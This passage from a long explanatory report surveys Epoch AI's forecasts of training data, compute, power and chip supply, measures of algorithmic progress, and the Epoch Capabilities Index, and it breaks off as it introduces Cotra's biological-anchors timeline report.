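That was only 4.5 times the size of the largest datasets already used. The formula gives 2.9 years from October 2022, and Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They expected low-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050, and images until between 2030 and 2060.

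### Why the date moved

Developers had passed the first limit by 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 11 trillion words, more than the central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. Demand had grown about as fast as projected, or slightly faster. The assumption about the mix of text was less accurate. The supply of books, papers and code limited the size of a dataset only if they had to make up a third or more of it, and developers could instead use more web text and filter it better.

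In the revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines can reach, holds about 510 trillion tokens. Filtering out poor text lowers that figure, but training on the rest several times raises it again, because a model loses little by seeing the same text a few times. These adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the 400 trillion effective tokens, about 33 times the earlier figure for high-quality text. The projected date for running out of text still moved by only about three years, because datasets were now larger and growing faster.

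They gave equal weight to the historical trend in demand and to a projection from compute. The second relies on a rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla model, about 20 training tokens per parameter. Since training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, the rule implies

tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6)

and a dataset of 400 trillion tokens corresponds to a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The median date was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train a smaller model on extra text because it is cheaper to run afterwards, and if leading developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, they would reach the limit about a year sooner.

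Villalobos and colleagues did not expect progress to stop there. Hiring writers would hardly help, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media and private messages could raise the stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, but using them would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and gravely violate users' privacy. They had more hope for synthetic data, text that models generate, though the evidence was mixed. Repeated training on model output can make later output uniform and unrealistic, but the approach had worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the result.

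### The text forecast in 2026

The range in the 2024 forecast begins in 2026, and no developer has disclosed a dataset close to the whole stock of text. Use may even have fallen behind the trend. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens in 2024, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, would reach 58 trillion in 2026. But Kaplan's statement that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP implies smaller datasets. That much compute is enough for 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 41 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter. This is weak evidence about the largest models, but it suggests that developers will use up the stock later than 2028.

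Reinforcement learning also lets developers add compute without adding human text, because the model's own attempts serve as training data. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that this may not be enough. Such training might mostly draw out abilities the model already has from pretraining, and natural text would run out at about the time growth in compute slows. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are evidence against the first point, at least in fields where a computer can check answers, but the question is still open in other fields.

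Repeating text would add little to the supply, because the figure of 400 trillion tokens already allows for repetition. Epoch considers the matter unsettled. In January 2026 it listed data scarcity among several three-month investigations it was ready to begin if funded.

### Four constraints on training in 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Sevilla and others at Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. They considered power, chips, data and latency, which is the unavoidable delay in passing data through a model. An H100-equivalent in the table is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

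| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch expected power to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would halve the power needed again, and runs would last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power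 as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

On the supply side, Epoch's central assumption was that US data-center capacity would grow 15 percent a year, from 40 to 90 gigawatts. Uses other than AI would take 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company could then put about 26 percent of that, or 8 gigawatts, into a single run. That is enough, but the 30 is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in either would change it a lot. If capacity grew by 10 percent a year, the total would be 71 gigawatts, and the same company could use only 3 for the run.

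Epoch thought that chipmakers had plenty of silicon wafers but were limited by high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. It projected that chip output would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

Text alone would not support the target of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch calculated that the whole indexed web is enough for about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of that. The rest has to come from images, video or repeated use of data. Epoch counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens of text but considered values from 2 to 290 plausible, so the upper end of the data range is close to a guess.

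Latency is the most distant limit. Models train on batches of text, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, with a delay of at least about 100 microseconds per layer. Adding chips does not remove this delay, and larger batches bring little benefit beyond a certain size.

Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not try to determine whether companies would pay for one. Runs would also reach about that size by 2030 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a 10,000-fold increase at that rate takes 6.6 years (ln 10,000 ÷ ln 4), which gives late 2029. Epoch's own check multiplied the largest runs of 2024, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by 4⁶, or 4,096, which also gives about 2 × 10²⁹. This arithmetic shows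 only that the target is on trend. Its feasibility depends on the estimates for power and chips, which can now be compared with more than two years of construction.

### Counting buildings and chips

Epoch relied largely on industry analysts and the plans of utilities and chipmakers for its 2024 estimates. Since November 2025 it has also tracked large AI data centers, using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the free public database that staff compile from these sources.

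In the images, staff look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. Staff count the units and their fans, estimate the capacity of each from manufacturers' specifications, and calculate

power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

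where the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time, and divide the power by the amount each chip needs.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch staff saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Other attempts went less well. The same kind of calculation gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building of that size, and staff later learned they had misidentified the cooling equipment.

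The model's power figures were between 77 and 118 percent of other estimates, where Epoch AI had them. Epoch had tuned the model partly on those same cases, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. Epoch expects about four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Outsiders can check the formulas more easily than the raw observations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch has published its method but not the details of how to analyze the images.

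Epoch AI now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing. The largest, an Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, already within the range Epoch gave for a single campus in 2030. Epoch estimates that the sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with an interval of 30 to 79 percent. If they have the same share of the power, the world total is about 33 gigawatts. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which would make the American share about 24 gigawatts. Epoch's central estimate in 2024 was 30 gigawatts by 2030. This rough comparison suggests that Epoch was too cautious about power, the constraint it considered most binding.

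The site with the most computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. A 100-day training run using the whole site, with 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization, would take about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a thirtieth of the 2030 target. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would grow thirtyfold in just under three years, by late 2029.

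AI chips can also be counted from sales, without finding the buildings that house them. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the server. For Nvidia, Epoch takes the company's reported revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using management's comments to investors, and then divides by estimated prices. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's estimates for the same period are 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent too high and 15 percent too low. Epoch took Huang's figures into account when it set its Hopper prices, so the Blackwell estimate is the better test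 of its method. Its figures for Google's chips are less certain because Google discloses no volumes, so Epoch has to work from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's supplier, and the estimated cost of parts.

The estimate that new capacity doubles every nine months, or grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, comes from these sales data. Epoch first published it on October 29, 2026. It covers the period since 2024, when growth was markedly slower than in 2023, when the factor was roughly 6. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. In 2024 Epoch expected chip output to grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year and new chips to become 1.44 times as fast each year, which together give a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. Growth so far has been within that range.

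A supply that grows 2.5 times a year cannot long support training runs that grow four- or fivefold, unless the leading developers take a larger share of it. They have room to do so, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year while the global stock tripled. If the three companies together started at 25 percent and grew fourfold a year, they would need the entire stock in just under five years, or in three if the stock grew only 2.5 times a year.

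### A shortage of compute for running models

Companies also need chips to serve their users. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Sevilla applied the same method to this demand in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter article that gives their own views, not the organization's. They estimated how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40 percent of global capacity, could produce text with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Producing text requires both arithmetic and moving data in and out of memory, and the slower of the two limits the speed. Their theoretical calculation was five times too optimistic on average, so they adjusted it to fit 111 real tests.

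Estimated supply was 20 billion tokens a second for ordinary requests, 6 billion for typical coding agents, and 500 million for requests with very long inputs. Applying the heavy use reported at Apple and Meta to every software engineer who uses AI daily gave an estimated demand of between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was growing 3.4 times a year and demand about 10 times. At those rates, demand would overtake the supply for coding agents in five months to three years. It may already have overtaken the supply for the longest requests.

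The demand figures are the weak part. They combine small and large models, and some of the growth occurred only because cheaper models made new uses affordable. Supply may also be growing faster than the rate assumed in the article. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that capacity for agentic work had risen 4.6-fold in a year, which would move the later of the two dates to more than four years away.

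When demand for compute exceeds supply, the price rises, and people with less valuable uses switch to smaller models. Anthropic had already reduced quotas at peak hours. Scientific American, which interviewed Heim, one of Epoch's founders, for *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, reported that developers were complaining of rate limits and blocked third-party tools.

### From inputs to abilities

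In September 2025, Epoch extended its projections from AI's inputs to its outputs in a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. *What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025) argues that scaling will probably continue until 2030 and will by then require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The full report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, lists the most credible reasons that progress might depart from trend: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or the automation of AI research.

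Owen then extrapolated progress on existing tests in four fields. By 2030, AI would write scientific software on its own from a description in plain language, help mathematicians turn proofs into a form a computer can check, and answer complex questions about laboratory protocols in biology. Owen expected further improvement in weather prediction, where AI models already rivaled conventional methods. Based on the experience of software engineers, Epoch AI predicted that such tools would eventually make scientists 10 to 20 percent more productive within their tasks. Owen warned that the effects on society could lag well behind, particularly in drug development.

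The mathematics projection was far too cautious. By January 2026, AI models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test. In October, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of which had been open for decades. Owen had projected that AI would help with the formal write-up in 2030, but it could already do more than that. Extrapolating test scores can estimate when models will reach the top of a test, but it gives little information about what they can do beyond it.

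AI progress on software tasks has also sped up. 80,000 Hours reports that the length of the programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and now doubles every four. Over the 15 months since Owen's report, task length would have grown about 4-fold at the older rate and about 13-fold at the newer one.

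## Measuring algorithmic progress and overall capability

Epoch's counts of chips and training runs measure physical compute. To convert it into effective compute, a forecaster also needs to know how fast methods are improving, which can't be found in permits or sales reports. Developers tend to adopt better methods and buy more chips at the same time. If a model beats its predecessor from three years earlier, it may have both a better design and fifty times the compute, and a forecaster can't tell from the two results alone how much each contributed.

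Researchers can separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute by retraining older models. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt well-known image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. Retraining takes a lot of work, though, and it covers only the models researchers choose to rebuild.

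In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a modified scaling law to published image-recognition results. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months. They also found that better methods and more compute had contributed about equally to progress. Epoch then applied the same approach to language models.

### A scaling law that includes the date

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took the ordinary scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D, with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year:

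effective parameters = N × e^(g × t)

effective data = D × e^(h × t)

error = A/(effective parameters)ᵃ + B/(effective data)ᵇ

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the rates at which methods improve. If g were 0.5, a model with a billion parameters would perform like one with 1.65 billion parameters from a year earlier. The formula omits the constant E, the error that always remains, because the data were too noisy to estimate it and leaving it out hardly changed the result.

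The regression estimates a and b mainly by comparing models of similar age but different size, and g and h mainly by comparing models of similar size but different age. Because training compute is 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the combined rate g + h. The compute needed to reach a fixed error therefore halves every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

The team collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, published between 2012 and 2023, and tested another 25 models themselves. All had results on at least one of three standard collections of text. Only about 231 had all the data the formula requires: the error, the publication date, the parameter count and the size of the training data. The main analysis excludes about 50 more because it uses at most three models per paper, to keep a paper with many similar models from counting too heavily.

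Such a formula can take many forms. For example, it could give each text collection its own constants or allow only data efficiency to improve. The team compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year (2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7), much faster than Cotra had assumed in the 2020 report.

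The interval corresponds to yearly factors of 1.8 to 6.3, which compound to gains of 18-fold to 10,000-fold over five years. The central estimate gives a 140-fold gain over the same period.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. That figure depends on whether one counts nine or ten years, since ten years at the 8.4-month rate give about 20,000 but nine give only 7,400. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which on a logarithmic scale makes it responsible for a little under 60 percent of the growth in effective compute. In a second calculation, the researchers averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, and attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains to compute and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

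The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning, prompting and other later steps. It also counts better training data as better methods, because the regression can't separate the two. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, accounts for about a fifth of the total, equivalent to a sevenfold increase in compute (interval 3.3 to 46). The team found no strong evidence that progress had sped up between 2012 and 2023, though their test could easily have missed a small change.

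They also had a doubt about the 22,000-fold figure that turned out to be important. They did not observe a saving that large, or even a 10,000-fold one, anywhere in the dataset. The figure assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in a tiny training run as in an enormous one. Versions of the formula in which the exponents a and b change over time, so that savings depend on size, predicted the left-out models almost as well.

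### Savings that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tested that assumption by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The project has ties to Epoch. Neil Thompson, who supervised it, advises Epoch and co-wrote the 2024 estimate, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the research. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and the team has since revised it.

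The researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) or the method for tracking word order. For each change, they measured the compute needed to reach a fixed error. Most changes reduced it by less than a factor of two. They then compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Together, the changes reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Some improvements evidently overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies published savings will overestimate the total.

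Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts designs, better data or better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including generous figures for these from other papers brought the total to about 76. The 2024 estimate was 22,000, nearly 300 times larger.

Their explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. They tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, with up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The compute needed by a modern transformer and by one without the improvements since 2017 differed by about the same factor at every size.

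A small difference in exponents can produce a large gap. Suppose, for illustration, that error is proportional to compute to the power -0.08 for the LSTM and -0.10 for the transformer. To match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^1.25 (0.10 ÷ 0.08 = 1.25). The transformer's saving is the ratio of the two, which grows as C^0.25, so every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes its advantage ten times larger, even if neither architecture improves.

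The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Developers who followed the older rule wasted little compute on small models, but more as their models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the newer rule saves and did not run new experiments for this estimate.

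They then extrapolated everything to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Compute saved, as a factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 |
| Other changes | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes multiply to a gain of about 1,300-fold, and the team could reconstruct 3,360-fold in total. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of that total (ln 1,300 ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88). The earlier paper's figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the team's total. The team suggests that data selection, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in its own exponents could explain the difference.

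The extrapolation is the weak point. If the largest transformer trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the run the table applies to. The two main changes still have a majority share if the difference between the exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller. But there is little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might show a smaller difference. The experiments also include no methods from after 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning.

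### If compute growth slows

In both papers, better methods cut the compute a frontier developer needs by a factor of thousands, but the estimates differ for developers away from the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have saved only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law gives over ten years. By their estimate, companies with large budgets have gained far more from new methods than small laboratories have.

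Forecasters usually project growth in compute and growth in efficiency separately and multiply them. While compute stays on trend, it doesn't matter whether efficiency gains come with time or with larger training runs, but it matters a great deal if power or chips run short. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, and find that a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM then grows 63 percent a year, or by a factor of about 2.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

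If growth in compute falls to 1.5 times a year but efficiency still improves 2.7 times a year regardless of scale, effective compute would grow fourfold annually, or about a thousandfold in five years. If efficiency instead depends entirely on scale and nobody discovers a new method, it would improve by only 15 percent a year, and effective compute would grow 1.7-fold annually, or about 15-fold in five years. The second case is extreme, since researchers will surely discover something. But they may find it harder, because a method that helps only in large runs looks unimpressive in a small trial, and fewer people would be able to afford a large one.

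Gundlach and colleagues also argue that a growth rate for algorithmic progress means little unless the older method used as the baseline is named. For example, a mixture-of-experts transformer is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. Comparing each year's larger model with an LSTM gives 63 percent progress a year, while comparing it with an ordinary transformer gives none. The paper also cites Parker Whitfill's separate argument that the 2024 study may overstate progress by about a factor of ten, because larger models tend to be more efficient too.

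Epoch's published work leaves open whether algorithmic progress depends on scale. Ho and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that older networks can be more efficient than transformers at small sizes. In its next estimate of algorithmic progress, in December 2025, Epoch again acknowledged that savings might grow faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. It did not have enough data to test this and assumed that the rates were equal.

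### Putting different tests on one scale

That next estimate needed a new measure of performance. A model's error at predicting text is a poor guide to whether it can write software, and most tests of practical skill can distinguish between models only briefly. Nearly every model scores close to zero when a test is new, and the best ones all score close to 100 percent a year or two later.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers were among the five authors. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

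expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(-slope × (ability - difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises beyond that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which tests unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slopes gives 0.37 and 0.97, which correspond to expected scores of 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

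Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the difficulty of those benchmarks. For example, if an easy and a hard benchmark each have a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 73 percent on the easy one has a capability 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. If the same model scores 27 percent on the hard one, its capability is 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. If an old model then scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark and a new model scores 50 percent on the hard one, the new model is 20 points more capable, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

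A computer finds all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no information about dates or training compute, yet the ability of the best models rose at a nearly constant rate of 0.55 units a year. The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 units.

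The scale also agrees fairly well with METR's "time horizon", which rates models by task length rather than test score. METR estimates the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model's ability on the scale accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

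### Sixfold a year, give or take a great deal

To get from abilities to algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much ability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within such a family the methods are constant, so any difference in ability must come from compute. With k known, they could subtract the effect of compute from every model and see how fast b was rising.

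Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To raise ability by that much with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a given ability was therefore falling about sixfold a year.

The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to set k. LLaMA gives a yearly factor of 5, LLaMA 2 gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. If extra compute did little for the LLaMA 3.1 models, the regression attributes nearly all later progress to better methods. The paper describes the LLaMA 3.1 figure as suspicious but finds no good reason to exclude it. Including statistical uncertainty, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

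The sixfold figure is more than twice the 2024 estimate but still falls within that estimate's interval. A higher number is plausible because benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which the earlier study left out. For example, that study would have missed the improvement across Anthropic's three Sonnet models, whose benchmark scores rose while their error at predicting text barely changed.

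On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Epoch's numbers neither confirm nor rule this out. If methods improve sixfold a year and training compute grows fivefold, methods account for 53 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Their share would be 38 percent if they improved 2.7-fold, and 65 percent at the 20-fold rate of LLaMA 3.1. Kaplan knows how much compute Anthropic used, while Epoch has to infer it from outside. But he published his conclusion without the measurements needed to check it, and he was writing about only one company.

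His other disclosure, that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less training compute than outsiders had thought, affects these estimates. When forecasters overestimate a model's compute, they attribute to compute some gains that came from better methods. Suppose their compute estimates were right for the models of 2023 and four times too high for those of 2026. The true efficiency gain over those three years would be four times larger than the calculated one. That is about 1.6 times larger per year, so a calculated gain of sixfold per year would become more than ninefold.

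Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, but it scored higher by about as much as the frontier normally advances in a year. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all algorithmic gains need a bigger final training run. It doesn't refute Gundlach and colleagues, who studied pretraining up to 2023, and progress may still depend on growing compute for experiments.

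### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. To give it convenient numbers, staff set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and score every other model relative to them. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. A model needs at least four results between 10 and 90 percent to get a score, because results near the ends of the range carry little information.

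| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The record before Fable 5.2 was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 is also well ahead of the 2025 projection of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the index's scale. That rate would have put the best model near 167 in November 2026.

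That month Epoch also changed how it calculates the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. The new method lets Epoch estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

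### The acceleration of 2024

With a long series of scores, Epoch could look for changes in the pace of progress. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' scores, and the best fit had them meeting in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards, almost twice as fast. On the index's scale, Epoch AI estimated the change as roughly 8 points a year before and 15 after. METR's time horizons showed a similar but smaller speedup, of 40 percent, in October 2024.

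The first result was not strong evidence on its own. When Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. The actual increase, a factor of 1.95, was just below their threshold of two. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain, which affects the earlier line most.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) returned to the question with a better test, fitting eight curves to the earlier part of each series and checking how well each predicted the later part. On three of four measures, a single straight line did worse than two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. They started from a higher level and were improving two to three times as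 fast as other models. By September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

There probably was an acceleration, but its cause is less certain. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break in the original analysis. Epoch also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so comparing reasoning models with others partly means comparing two periods. Developers changed several things in those months, and the index can't separate their effects.

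The speedup may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that accelerated rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers, so they do not confirm the speedup independently. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

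Fable 5.2 could be a sign of a further speedup, though one model isn't enough to establish a new trend. Epoch's trend for reasoning models predicted a record of about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2's score is right at the upper edge of that interval.

### Where the index goes wrong

A rise from 140 to 150 on Epoch's index counts as equal to one from 100 to 110, but this depends on the shape of the curve that Epoch chose. When the index was new, five points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady rise in the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon. Forecasters have to decide which measure matters for their question.

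A single number also hides how models differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores for each subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Its overall score was 166 at the time and had risen to 169 by November, because Epoch refits all the scores together as new results arrive. Even the score of a model with no new results can change slightly.

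Developers can train their models for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index then overestimates those models. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than others, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers also choose which results to publish, so Epoch runs many tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which include poor results as well as good ones.

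Other weaknesses are statistical. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, without any model answering a new question. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because few models have done well enough to locate the middle of the curve. Perfect scores are also a problem, because the formula never reaches 100 percent, however capable the model. Epoch lowers such scores to 99.9 percent before fitting, and Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

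Epoch has checked the index most directly by giving models work that its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people graded their work by the standard they expect of a colleague. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Epoch's newsletter. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent.

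In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two at the top of the index. None met Epoch's standard for employees, so even a record score on the index doesn't mean a model can do a staff member's job.

The October results also fit poorly with the index's ranking of the leading models. The index gives a 99 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but the two did about equally well on the staff's tasks. A small set of tasks from one research organization can't show which ranking is right for work in general, and hand grading involves judgment. But the 99 percent figure accounts only for uncertainty about the scores, not for the chance that the benchmarks measure something other than the ability to do a job.

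## Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive

To get a date from growth rates, a forecaster also has to estimate how much effective compute transformative AI requires, which nobody can measure before it exists. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated this requirement for Open Philanthropy from comparisons with biology. In 2023, Epoch tried to estimate it from a scaling law.

### Biological anchors

Cotra worked on the report from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. It is more than 200 pages long with its appendices, but the calculation has only four main inputs:

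- **Compute required:** the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020
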